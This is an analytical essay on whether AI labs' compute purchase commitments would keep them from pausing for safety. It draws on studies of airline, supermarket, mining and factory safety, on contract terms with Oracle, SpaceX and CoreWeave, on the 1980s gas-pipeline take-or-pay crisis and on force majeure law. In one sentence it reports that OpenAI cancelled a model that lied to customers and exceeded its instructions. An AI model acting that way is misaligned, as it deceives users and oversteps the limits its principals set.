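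Amodei says that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice. This seems fair of OpenAI too.

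### Google and Meta

Google and Meta can pay for their data centres with advertising revenue, so comparing them with other labs gives a rough way to separate the effect of competition from the effect of compute commitments. If only labs with heavy commitments rushed releases, the commitments would be a plausible cause.

Google has also rushed releases. It released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported at the time that employees who tested Bard had urged the company not to release it. Two years later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, weeks before publishing the model's safety report. Google may have hurried because chatbots threatened its search engine, but its compute bills can't explain the rush.

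Meta and Google DeepMind can pay for compute without revenue from AI models, yet senior staff at both agreed with their counterparts elsewhere that competition kept any one lab from slowing down. The signatories in July included Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to Nolan.

So competition alone seems enough to make a lab hurry, and it probably explains more of the labs' conduct so far than the contracts do. The evidence for this is limited to two Google products and the signatures of individual employees, and we can't tell from it how long Google or Meta would hold back a dangerous model. The contracts could still make a small difference, because OpenAI would find it much harder than Google to do without a year of AI revenue.

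### The largest payments are still to come

The commitments in the table are larger than what the labs were paying when they decided to stop, because suppliers had not yet delivered much of the capacity. Anthropic's annual payments will rise steeply from late 2027, and it will have less spare cash by then if it spends its reserves on growth.

The stops were also brief and left most of the machines available for other work. OpenAI's training halt lasted two weeks for most of the models it planned to sell. No release hold made customers wait much longer than about three months for a better model, and demand for compute was so high that labs could use the freed capacity almost immediately. These cases show that a lab with large compute commitments will hold back one model or delay one training run, but not whether it would stop capabilities research for a year while its payments were at their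 peak and a rival was selling a better product.

Anthropic may face a slightly harder test in January 2027, when its six-week delay is due to end. The company chose that length itself, presumably with some idea of what it could afford. If its security or alignment work is late by then, it will have to decide whether to accept a longer, unplanned delay.

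## What other industries show about fixed obligations and safety

The labs' record of holding back models is short and comes from a period when they had cash and more demand than they could serve. Researchers who study airlines, factories, mines and supermarkets have decades of data, including on firms in much worse financial shape. Most find that a firm short of money becomes somewhat less careful.

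A simple comparison of profitable and unprofitable firms is weak evidence that losses make firms less safe. Bad management may cause both the losses and the injuries, and because accidents cost money, the losses may be a result of poor safety. The better studies follow the same firm through good and bad years, or look for a sudden change in its finances that had nothing to do with safety.

### Airline profits and accidents

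Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She related each airline's accidents in a given year to its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) the year before, controlling for the number and length of flights and the general improvement in safety over the period. An increase in margin of 7.6 percentage points, one standard deviation in her data, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with an average record in the 1980s, that would be 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

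This estimate is only marginally significant. But when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, the link became stronger and more precise. That counts against the explanation that some managers are good at both profit and safety. Earlier studies had found little connection, probably because they covered too few accidents. A separate analysis by Evans, covering 105 airlines from 1970 to 1987, gave nearly the same estimate as Rose's, but with less precision.

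The link was strongest at small airlines. Rose found no clear effect at the six largest, which included American, Delta and United, but accidents are so rare that this difference could be chance. She found a sharper difference in reports of near misses and other hazards from 1981 to 1986. One extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, while higher profits were associated with more reports at the largest, although careful airlines may report more of what goes wrong.

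Rose mainly measured airlines' profitability rather than their debt. Dionne, Gagné and colleagues also examined debt in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (1997). According to Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), that study found some evidence that debt affected accidents, but only at airlines with negative equity, meaning they owed more than their assets were worth. The owners of such an airline have little left to lose from a crash, so they have less reason to pay to prevent one.

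Service can also deteriorate before a company reaches that point. Cohn and Wardlaw report that *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2013) found that airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals. These are failures of service rather than safety, but they happen often enough to measure well.

### Supermarkets that took on debt

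Leveraged buyouts of supermarkets are the closest match to a company choosing to take on large fixed payments. In a leveraged buyout, investors buy a company mostly with borrowed money, which the company then has to repay. After a typical supermarket buyout, the company's debt was more than ten times its equity.

Matsa (2006), in *The Impact of Financial Incentives on Firm Behavior*, measured how often products were missing from supermarket shelves. He used records from the government surveyors who visit shops to calculate US inflation, which included about 5 million observations of nearly 220,000 items at 9,500 stores between 1988 and 2005. He compared the same stores before and after a buyout, using other supermarkets to account for national trends.

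Products were out of stock about 9% more often after a buyout, and shortages stayed high for years. The estimate was 13% in a comparison of whole firms over time and smaller in one that followed individual items. Shortages were not unusually high or low in the two years before the deals, which suggests that the buyouts caused the change.

As another check, Matsa compared products from warehouses with those that manufacturers' distributors deliver directly to the shops, such as soft drinks and bread. The distributors usually take the lead in restocking the products they deliver. After a buyout, warehouse products ran out more often, but directly delivered products did not. A general decline in customers or neighbourhoods would probably have affected both.

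*Running on Empty?* (Matsa, 2011) concludes that heavily indebted supermarkets seemed to reduce quality to keep cash for debt payments. This could leave even the owners worse off. Safeway, which took on large loans in 1986, cut its inventory by $75 million within two years and saved $19 million a year. But Matsa estimated that the cut reduced its long-run profits by about $68 million, according to Kellogg Insight's *Missing in Aisle 5*.

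The study is useful because the stores' payments changed while the business stayed much the same, and the evidence on labs lacks such a comparison. However, an empty shelf is very different from a dangerous AI model.

### Cash shortages, injuries and recalls

Cohn and Wardlaw linked US government records of workplace injuries to the accounts of 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries at the same workplace were 5.6% higher the following year. Injuries that made a worker miss at least a day rose by 6.5%. The 5.6% increase is larger than existing estimates of how much a safety inspection that ends in a fine reduces injuries. Injuries were related to earlier debt but not to later debt, so the cost of the injuries probably didn't cause the borrowing.

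They then looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had:

- In 2004 a temporary tax cut let companies bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Injuries fell at companies with foreign profits, compared with similar companies that had none.
- When credit dried up in 2007–08, some companies happened to have a lot of debt due for repayment. Their injury rates rose relative to others'.
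- When oil prices rose, oil companies had more to spend on their other businesses. Injuries fell at their workplaces outside oil production.

Converted to a common scale, the results imply that one standard deviation of extra cash flow (about 15% of a company's assets) reduces injuries by 8–12%. After the tax cut and the oil price rises, the effect was stronger at companies with more debt.

Each test has weaknesses. The companies with debt due in the crisis differed from the comparison group, and the oil test covers only 19 companies. When Cohn and Wardlaw compared companies only within the same industry, the effect of the tax cut stayed the same size but was no longer statistically significant in one of their two models. But the three events were unrelated and the results were all in the same direction, so together they are better evidence than any one alone.

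Wardlaw told The Safety Mag that firms with cash problems often pay their debts "at the expense of softer claims", whose value is hard to measure or appears only later. Safety testing at an AI lab fits that description well.

Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found a similar pattern in product recalls. Companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Companies with more debt due at the start of the financial crisis also had more recalls. Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger because someone has to notice the fault and act on it. A company short of cash has a reason to delay, so recall counts could understate the problem.

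Lenders can add to the pressure before a borrower misses a payment. Loan agreements contain conditions called covenants, such as a limit on total debt, and breaking one gives lenders more say over how the borrower is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety gets worse after such a breach, and attributes this to the cost-cutting that lenders impose.

### Findings that point the other way

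Debt could also make a company safer. It may force lazy managers to run it more efficiently, and well-run factories tend to have fewer injuries. Filer and Golbe (2003) found that companies with more debt had fewer violations of US workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw object that the sample was small and that the study did not compare the same firms over time. Cuts to safety spending might also injure people without breaking any rule.

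A stronger counterexample is a later paper by Cohn and Wardlaw themselves, written with Nestoriak and published in 2021. They found that injury rates fell substantially after private equity firms bought companies, even though such purchases usually add debt. They argue that leaving the stock market freed managers from pressure for good quarterly results. If so, shareholder pressure did more damage than the debt. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction when it sold shares to the public in November.

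Managers also have personal reasons to keep their companies out of financial distress. Gormley and Matsa found that unmonitored managers often "play it safe", giving up some of the company's value to reduce that risk, according to Matsa's summary of their 2016 paper. Amodei's decision to buy less compute than his view of the technology would justify could be an example, though he would call it prudent. But reducing financial risk can mean releasing a model on time, so this kind of caution doesn't always favour a pause.

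A valuable reputation can also protect quality when customers can go elsewhere. Matsa (2011), in *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry*, found that competition from Wal-Mart reduced shortages at rival supermarkets by about a third. This effect was several times as large as the increase in shortages after a buyout.

That works because shoppers can see an empty shelf. A lab's customers will likewise notice a model that lies to them or exceeds its instructions, the faults OpenAI cited when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* pointed out that customers don't see most of the testing. So reputation gives a lab good reason to fix the faults its customers experience, but less reason to spend money on reducing dangers to everyone else.

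### When business is too good

Two studies suggest that safety can suffer even when money isn't short. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examined US metal mines, whose income depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When the price of its metal rose, a mine had more money for safety, but injuries and violations of safety rules increased substantially.

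The reason seems to be that time spent on safety costs more when output is worth more. Stopping a machine for an inspection costs a mine little when metal prices are low and a lot when they are high. Charles and colleagues could separate this effect from the effect of having more cash, because some price changes only gave mines more cash. Those changes reduced injuries, as Cohn and Wardlaw's work would predict. In an ordinary boom, the pressure to produce outweighed the benefit of the extra cash.

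Madsen, of Brigham Young University, found a different pattern at 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. An accident became 7% less likely for every 10% that profits were above or below the target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Madsen didn't think managers consciously traded safety for profit. An airline just short of its target can still reach it through small savings, while one far above or below it gains little from them.

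Madsen's finding partly conflicts with that of Rose, who found more accidents as profits fell. She fitted a single trend across good and bad results, so she could have missed a peak in accidents at middling profits, and her data end four years before Madsen's begin. Caskey and Ozel give Madsen some support, as they found more workplace injuries at companies that met or only just beat analysts' profit forecasts.

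### How far the findings carry over to labs

None of these studies measured take-or-pay contracts. Most concern debt, while labs mainly owe purchase and lease payments. The difference has little effect on a company's cash, since it owes a fixed sum on a fixed date in either case. Cohn and Wardlaw's three events are especially relevant because they changed how much cash companies had available, regardless of what kind of payments they owed.

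Unlike interest on an old loan, a lab's payments to Google buy computing time, which the lab can use for safety research. Lenders also have more practice than compute suppliers at taking control of companies that owe them money. But suppliers can gain similar leverage. Google, for example, has the right to tie some of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets.

The people at risk are also different. Most of the harm in these studies fell on a company's own customers and workers, who can leave, sue or demand higher pay. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each extra injury cost a company about $99,000 in value, yet firms short of cash still allowed more injuries. An accident with a frontier model could hurt millions of people who have no contract with the lab, and the lab couldn't pay damages greater than its own worth. It would therefore bear a smaller share of the harm, so financial pressure could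 affect its safety spending more than it did at these firms.

Access to money suggests the opposite. Bernini, Guillou and Bellone (2013) studied 6,229 French exporters and found that debt was associated with lower product quality only at firms whose own resources didn't cover their current expenses. By that test, Anthropic is in the safer group, since its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI expects to spend far more than it takes in over the years to 2030, which puts it in the riskier group. However, its investors have so far covered the shortfall, and few small exporters could count on that.

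Rose's largest airlines look like the best comparison for a rich lab, and they showed no clear effect. She suggests several possible reasons. One is that large airlines can raise money more easily, which is also true of the leading labs. Another is that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, may have supervised the largest ones more closely. No regulator inspects AI labs as the FAA inspects airlines. If close supervision was what protected the big airlines' passengers, a lab with $250 billion in the bank could still behave more like a small airline, because it decides for itself how much to spend on safety.

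The effects in these studies are also small compared with the uncertainty about how likely an AI disaster is. Suppose a model release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. A 10% increase, typical of the factory results, would raise that to 1.1%. This is worth preventing, but it matters far more whether the original chance is 1% or 5%. The studies also cover ordinary fluctuations at established companies, so they provide little evidence about a firm whose annual bills may double by 2030. They count frequent, mostly small harms, and the same statistical methods can't be applied to a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

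### A growing lab and one that misses its plan

Most of the findings predict little trouble for a lab in Anthropic's present position and more for a lab with disappointing sales:

| Finding | Growing lab with plenty of cash | Lab that has missed its revenue plan |
|---|---|---|
| Mines have more injuries when prices rise (Charles and colleagues) | Trouble | Less trouble, as demand is weaker |
| Airlines have most accidents when profits are near target (BYU News) | Trouble if it is only just on plan | Trouble after a narrow miss, less after a wide one |
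| Injuries rise when cash falls (Cohn and Wardlaw) | Little trouble | Trouble, especially with heavy debts |
| Supermarkets cut quality after taking on debt (Matsa) | Trouble only once payments absorb most of its cash | Trouble |
| Safety worsens when lenders gain control (*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety*) | None | Trouble if the miss breaks a funding condition |
| Debt affects airline accidents only when equity is negative (Dionne and colleagues) | None | Trouble only if it owes more than it is worth |

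The mining result is the most worrying one for a successful lab. In early 2026 Anthropic's customers paid several times the cost of the compute that served them. Like a mine manager, Anthropic had a financial reason to cut back on safety work, because every machine that ran a safety test could have been serving paying customers, and every week of delay postponed sales.

However, that temptation comes from demand, not from the contracts. A lab that rented all its machines by the hour would face it just as much. Long contracts might even reduce it, because a lab with more machines than its customers need can run extra tests at almost no cost. So if a booming lab became careless, that would not by itself be evidence against its compute commitments.

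The commitments are more likely to cause trouble after a bad year. Suppose Anthropic's revenue stopped growing in 2028, when its compute payments will average well over $100 billion a year. It would have idle machines, so tests that mainly use compute would add little expense, but it would still have to pay for staff and outside evaluators, and delays would still cost it revenue. Evidence from factories and supermarkets suggests that managers would look for savings in those areas first, because the benefits are slow to appear and hard to measure. Hiring replacements later could be difficult because, as Matsa reports in summarizing work with Brown, people are less willing to apply to companies in distress. A new model would also be the lab's best chance of winning customers back, so each month of extra testing would delay revenue it badly needed.

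## How firm the commitments are when plans change

A lab that has missed its revenue plan could ask its suppliers for easier terms instead of cutting its safety work. Whether that would help depends on how binding the contracts are when a buyer wants to get out of them. OpenAI has already revised its plans twice, and other buyers have withdrawn from data centre deals.

### OpenAI's targets and its contracts

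In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion. Three months later OpenAI gave investors a target less than half as large, and by July 2026 its private presentation had a figure between the two.

| Date | Planned spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | To 2030 | $120 billion |
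| July 2026 | About $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | $171 billion |

Measured per year, the February cut was about 31%, and by July OpenAI had reversed nearly all of it. These averages are rough, because OpenAI probably expected to spend much of the $1.4 trillion in the later years. Stan also cautions that the February figure covered compute and the July figure computing power and infrastructure, so part of the rise may reflect a change of definition.

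The February cut probably didn't alter any large signed contract. OpenAI had by then agreed to pay Oracle about $300 billion and Microsoft $250 billion, and Quinn Emanuel lists a further $38 billion for Amazon and $22 billion for CoreWeave. These commitments total $610 billion, very close to the new target, though some of the payments may fall after 2030. OpenAI therefore seems to have cut its plan to roughly what it had already agreed to spend. Its contract with Amazon has since grown to about $138 billion.

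Much of the rest had never been binding. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the lab installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. In February 2026 they replaced the letter with a $30 billion share purchase. OpenAI has also added obligations since July. In August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's energy company, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026).

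A lab can drop hundreds of billions of dollars from its plans within a few months and still owe its suppliers as much as before, so news that OpenAI has "cut" its spending is weak evidence that it could cut its bills during a pause.

### Sites that buyers gave up

Buyers have left individual sites more easily, usually before the capacity was built. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a planned expansion of their campus in Abilene, Texas. Microsoft later took the neighbouring site. OpenAI kept the capacity it had already contracted for in Abilene, and the developer found another tenant within weeks because large sites with power were scarce.

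Microsoft withdrew from a planned data centre at Loughton, near London, where it had agreed to lease capacity from Nscale, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). Patrizio (2026), in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, attributes the withdrawal to delays in electricity supply. Microsoft also declined an option for 700 megawatts at Nscale's planned campus in Texas, but its signed agreement for the rest of the campus stayed in place, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026).

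Some of Anthropic's commitments are also not firm. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that about $213.8 billion (24%) of the $895.4 billion in the 2 November filing was either open to termination or conditional on something that hadn't happened yet, such as a supplier obtaining finance, a building or a permit. Anthropic can't count on these exits when it wants to pause, and they would save little at first, because only $4.3 billion of this amount was due by September 2027.

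### Anthropic's right to leave SpaceX

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are the main exception to its strict terms. When SpaceX published its final prospectus in June 2026, either company could give 90 days' notice after an initial three months. That right still exists, but the two companies have postponed it. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the June terms with those in Anthropic's October filing:

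| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total if the contracts run to the end | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027, for two contracts |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April and end of May 2027 |

If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay SpaceX at most $18.6 billion from December 2026 until both contracts ended. After that it would save about $37 billion a year, more than the combined minimums it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which average about $34 billion a year. From the spring of 2027, Anthropic could end its largest compute bill without anyone's permission. This makes a long research pause considerably more affordable than it looks from the headline total. It does not make the current six-week training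 delay more affordable, because that delay is due to end before any notice could take effect.

It is unclear how Anthropic's headline total accounts for the right to cancel the SpaceX contract. The $213.8 billion category can't include all the SpaceX payments, because only $4.3 billion of it is due by September 2027 and SpaceX charges more than that in two months. Either the total counts the remaining payments as firm, although Anthropic can cancel them, or it leaves them out.

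SpaceX can also cancel its compute agreement with Anthropic. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya has suggested SpaceX could cancel during a shortage and offer Anthropic the same machines at two or three times the price, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). Musk replied that both sides can cancel, and that SpaceX would lose revenue if compute became plentiful and cheap.

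SpaceX has given other customers similar terms. Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month and, from 2027, can end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

### When a supplier would agree to less

Most contracts have no such exit, so the lab has to bargain with its supplier. The supplier will compare any offer with what it would get by refusing. That depends on how much another customer would pay for the machines and whether the lab could pay if the supplier held it to the contract.

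Suppose a lab owes 100 for a year of computing it no longer wants. The supplier must deduct from that debt whatever it earns by renting the machines to someone else, much as CoreWeave must deduct resale proceeds if OpenAI defaults. If the lab went bankrupt, the supplier would recover 20% of the remaining debt.

| | New customer would pay 100 | New customer would pay 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab can pay in full | Lab leaves at no cost | Lab still owes 70 |
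| Lab would go bankrupt | Supplier takes the new customer | Supplier accepts any offer above 44 |

Suppose a customer that owes a supplier 100 goes bankrupt. If the supplier enforces the contract, it gets 44, made up of 30 from a new customer and 20% of the remaining 70. It would therefore rather halve the bill and collect 50. It has no such reason to reduce the bill of a customer that can pay in full.

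A lab with enough cash to survive a safety pause has a weaker case for a discount on its compute commitments. Anthropic, for example, has about $250 billion, so it can't credibly tell Google that it is unable to pay. If labs paused together, spare machines would fetch low prices, and a solvent lab would still owe most of its original bill.

A lab isn't always free to resell computing capacity it no longer needs. OpenAI, for example, needs CoreWeave's consent. A supplier with spare machines might refuse, to keep the lab from undercutting it.

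How firm a commitment is also depends on how much the supplier relies on the customer. Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's share would approach half if it paid the full $3.1 billion a month and SpaceX's other sales stayed the same. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if Anthropic left. That was probably true in 2026, while compute was scarce.

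### What Oracle would lose if OpenAI asked to delay

Oracle depends heavily on one customer and has borrowed to serve it. At the end of November 2025 it reported remaining performance obligations of $523 billion, of which OpenAI's $300 billion would be about 57%. Oracle's debt exceeded $130 billion, according to Quinn Emanuel, and it had another $248 billion in new lease commitments. Those leases mostly run for 15 to 19 years and OpenAI's contract runs for five, so Oracle is counting on demand for the buildings long after the current contract ends.

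Other companies have borrowed against the same sites. Quinn Emanuel lists $38 billion of loans for data centres in Texas and Wisconsin, $18 billion for one in New Mexico and $10 billion for Abilene. The two largest last four years, so the borrowers will have to refinance them around 2029, when lenders will want to see that the tenant is paying.

Investors noticed the dependence early, and the price of insuring Oracle's debt against default roughly quadrupled in late 2025. In January 2026 bondholders sued the company, alleging that it had hidden how much more it planned to borrow.

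On 20 November 2026 Oracle announced that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI", with vendor financing in place. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that the statement followed a $20 billion sale of debt and shares, and that Oracle's share price rose by up to 3.3% in late trading. The announcement settles whether Oracle can afford to build, but Oracle's forecasts also depend on whether OpenAI can afford to pay, which remains unsettled. Oracle is aiming for more than $30 billion of free cash flow in the financial year ending in May 2029. That $30 billion would disappear if OpenAI held back half of one average year's payment and Oracle's costs stayed the same.

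Having the money also lets Oracle wait longer for a late payment without running short. But once Oracle has spent the money on chips and buildings for OpenAI, it has more to lose if OpenAI backs out, so it has more reason to accept a delay.

The cost of a delay would depend mainly on whether the chips had arrived. Suppose OpenAI asked to postpone an average year's bill, $60 billion, by one year. If Oracle had to borrow the whole amount at 7%, the delay would cost it $4.2 billion in interest, which OpenAI could offer to cover. If the chips were already installed, they would also sit idle for a year, unless another customer could use them, and lose perhaps a fifth of their useful life. Oracle would probably want OpenAI to pay for that loss too.

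| Who | What a one-year delay would cost |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Postponed revenue, while its rent and interest continue |
| Site owners and their lenders | Little while Oracle pays its rent, but harder refinancing around 2029 |
| Oracle's shareholders and bondholders | Lower prices for their shares and bonds |
| Chip makers | Later sales of any chips Oracle hasn't yet bought |
| OpenAI | Compensation to Oracle, and dearer borrowing afterwards |

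Oracle has already tried to pass on a delay of its own. In September 2026 it notified the developer of a New Mexico data centre that energy delays outside its control had disrupted the project, according to *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026). *Oracle force majeure on US data center showcases AI infrastructure risks* (Rao, 2026) reported that officials had held up permits for the site's power and that Oracle might seek to postpone its lease payments. The notice alone revived worries about data-centre debt, according to *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026). A request from OpenAI to delay payments across several sites would presumably alarm lenders much more.

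### The gas pipelines' take-or-pay crisis

No AI lab has yet tried to escape take-or-pay contracts on a large scale. American gas pipelines did in the 1980s.

At the time, pipeline companies bought gas from producers and resold it to local utilities. Federal price controls had helped cause severe shortages, and in the winter of 1976–77 some factories and schools had to close. In 1978 Congress raised the price ceilings and began to remove them. The companies rushed to secure supplies, and where a ceiling still kept them from offering a higher price, they competed on other contract terms. Many promised to pay for 75–90% of what a well could deliver, whether or not they took the gas.

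A recession, energy saving and cheaper oil then cut US gas consumption by about a fifth between 1979 and 1986. Pipeline companies had contracted for far more gas than they could sell, often at prices well above the cost of new supplies.

Regulators made the mismatch worse before they eased it. In 1984 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate pipelines, largely freed local utilities from their minimum payments to the pipelines. In 1985 it encouraged pipelines to carry gas that customers had bought directly from producers. Customers could now leave while the pipelines were still bound by their own purchase contracts, the same mismatch that Kahn found at Anthropic.

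By the middle of the decade, unsettled take-or-pay claims had reached roughly $10 billion, or about $30 billion in today's money. Pipelines and producers settled most of them individually, commonly for a small fraction of their face value. The pipelines eventually paid about $10 billion in total to settle claims worth several times as much, including many that arose later.

A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that FERC couldn't open up the pipelines without dealing with these liabilities. FERC's response, Order 500, let pipelines share the cost of settlements with their customers. A pipeline that absorbed 25% of its costs could charge customers another 25% as a fixed fee and try to recover the remaining half through a surcharge on gas volumes. The order also gave pipelines some leverage over producers, who generally had to let any gas a pipeline carried to other buyers for them count against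 what the pipeline owed. Customers ended up bearing more than half of the settlement costs.

Some pipelines still failed. Columbia Gas Transmission renegotiated many of its contracts in 1985, but it filed for bankruptcy in 1991 and used the process to reject thousands of expensive contracts. It emerged from bankruptcy in 1995.

So take-or-pay contracts can give way when enough buyers can't pay, and governments can decide who bears the loss. That weakens the claim that a lab's contracts would force it to keep racing whatever happened. But the pipelines had advantages that labs lack:

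- FERC could make gas customers contribute, because many of them had no other pipeline. A lab's customers can switch to a rival.
- Producers needed the pipelines to reach other buyers, whereas a cloud company doesn't need OpenAI's help to rent out its machines.
- A pipeline that paid for gas it didn't take could often collect it later. An unused hour of computing is gone for good, and the chips keep losing value.

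The pipeline settlements also took years. A lab that wanted to pause for six months would have to pay its bills during the pause and dispute them afterwards. The pipeline case is therefore more relevant to a long slowdown that a government orders or organises, because the government could write rules for sharing the losses, as FERC did.

### What renegotiating would cost a lab

Even a successful renegotiation could leave a lab worse off, for example if compute is scarce or expensive when it wants to resume. Suppose Anthropic stopped renting from SpaceX for a six-month pause and saved $18.6 billion. If it then had to rent the same machines at double the price, the extra cost would use up the saving in six months, or in three months at triple the price. In a glut, it might instead get the machines back for less than it pays now.

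Anthropic could also lose funding from the companies that supply its compute. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. If Anthropic asked Amazon to deliver machines later, the money might come later too. Google's offer of up to $20 billion depends partly on Anthropic's revenue and partly on conditions in its compute contracts with other companies. These sums are small compared with Anthropic's current cash but could matter after a few bad years.

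A supplier that has borrowed against its customer contracts may also need its lenders' agreement before it lets a customer pay less. Quinn Emanuel describes a $7.5 billion loan for which CoreWeave pledged its customer contracts and its chips as security.

If a concession to a lab led a supplier to default, the damage could spread to companies that had never dealt with the lab. In an example from Quinn Emanuel, a default on one CoreWeave loan triggers defaults on its others. CoreWeave then can't pay rent to the companies that own its data centres, and investors who bought securities backed by that rent lose their income. *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble* (Hoffman, 2026) makes a similar point about insurers and other backers. This risk gives suppliers a reason to compromise quietly, but it also gives a lab a reason not to ask for concessions, because several of its other suppliers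 may rely on the same lenders, who could become less willing to finance the lab's next data centre.

Shareholders would react before any of this happened. In April 2026, reports that OpenAI had missed revenue goals pushed down the shares of Oracle and SoftBank, though nobody had asked to change a contract. OpenAI still has to sell its own shares, probably in 2027, and buyers would take a request for relief shortly beforehand as a sign that it couldn't pay its bills. OpenAI would therefore have a strong incentive to keep paying in full until the sale closed, even if it no longer needed the machines.

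## Whether a government-ordered pause would excuse payment

A lab that pauses by choice needs its suppliers' consent to pay less, and in most cases the same would probably be true if a government ordered the pause. Courts can excuse a buyer from paying when an order prevents the supplier from delivering or makes what the buyer bought almost worthless. A ban on training large models would do neither, because the supplier could still provide the machines and the lab could still use them for other work.

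The lab would look first to its force majeure clause, a contract term that excuses or delays performance when listed events outside a party's control prevent it. Quinn Emanuel's *Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout* (2026) warns that proving such an event happened is not enough. A court also has to decide which obligation the event prevented, what relief the clause gives, and whether the party asking for relief gave notice and tried to limit the damage. That party has to prove each point.

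### Which events the clause covers

New York courts read force majeure clauses narrowly. In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), the operator of a roller-skating rink lost the liability insurance that its lease required and couldn't replace it. New York's highest court refused to excuse the operator because the clause didn't specifically list loss of insurance. New York courts also limit catch-all wording to events of the same kind as those listed. Delaware courts are more willing to enforce a broad catch-all as written when both parties are sophisticated companies.

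If a clause lists war, fire and flood, "or any other cause beyond a party's control", a lab could plausibly argue in Delaware that this includes a ban on training. A New York judge would probably reject that argument because a ban is too different from the listed events.

The difference matters much less if the clause lists government orders. CoreWeave's 2025 agreement with OpenAI, governed by New York law, lists "government actions or restrictions". But a clause may protect only one side. The force majeure clause in CoreWeave's contract with Meta opens by excusing CoreWeave for "acts of government", with no matching excuse for Meta.

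### Why the excuse rarely reaches payment

OpenAI's clause expressly leaves out both companies' payment obligations, so OpenAI must go on paying for whatever CoreWeave still provides.

The agreement also lets CoreWeave suspend service to comply with a court injunction, a law-enforcement order or a binding demand from a regulator with authority over it. OpenAI's fees for that service then stop, unless OpenAI's breach of the agreement was the sole cause of the order.

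Whether a lab would still have to pay depends largely on whom the government orders to stop. If a regulator ordered CoreWeave to switch off OpenAI's machines for six months, OpenAI would owe nothing for them during that time. If the regulator instead ordered OpenAI to stop using them, CoreWeave could leave the machines running and keep billing OpenAI.

OpenAI's right to cancel after 30 days has the same limit. It applies when an outside event causes "any failure or delay" for that long. OpenAI could argue that its own inability to train a model counts, but it never promised CoreWeave that it would train one, so it is hard to see what it would have failed to do. (The confidential order forms could be more generous.)

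Delaware's broader reading might not help with payment either. In *Simon Property Group v. Regal Entertainment Group* (2022), a Delaware court enforced a broad force majeure clause against a cinema company whose mall the government had closed during the pandemic. The company still had to pay its rent, as Quinn Emanuel explains.

### Notice, mitigation and cause

A lab could lose a good claim by giving notice too late. OpenAI's agreement requires notice within 24 hours of the event. Other contracts allow longer, but courts generally enforce whatever the parties agreed. In a 2012 bankruptcy case involving Magna Entertainment, the court accepted that a force majeure event had occurred but refused to extend the contract, because the company hadn't followed the notice procedure.

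A lab also takes a risk if it announces that a government order has ended its duty to pay. If a court later disagrees, the supplier may be able to treat the announcement as a breach. New York law lets a party to a complex long-term contract demand assurance that the other party will perform, if it has reasonable grounds for doubt. A supplier could make that demand soon after a pause began and treat a failure to answer as a refusal to perform.

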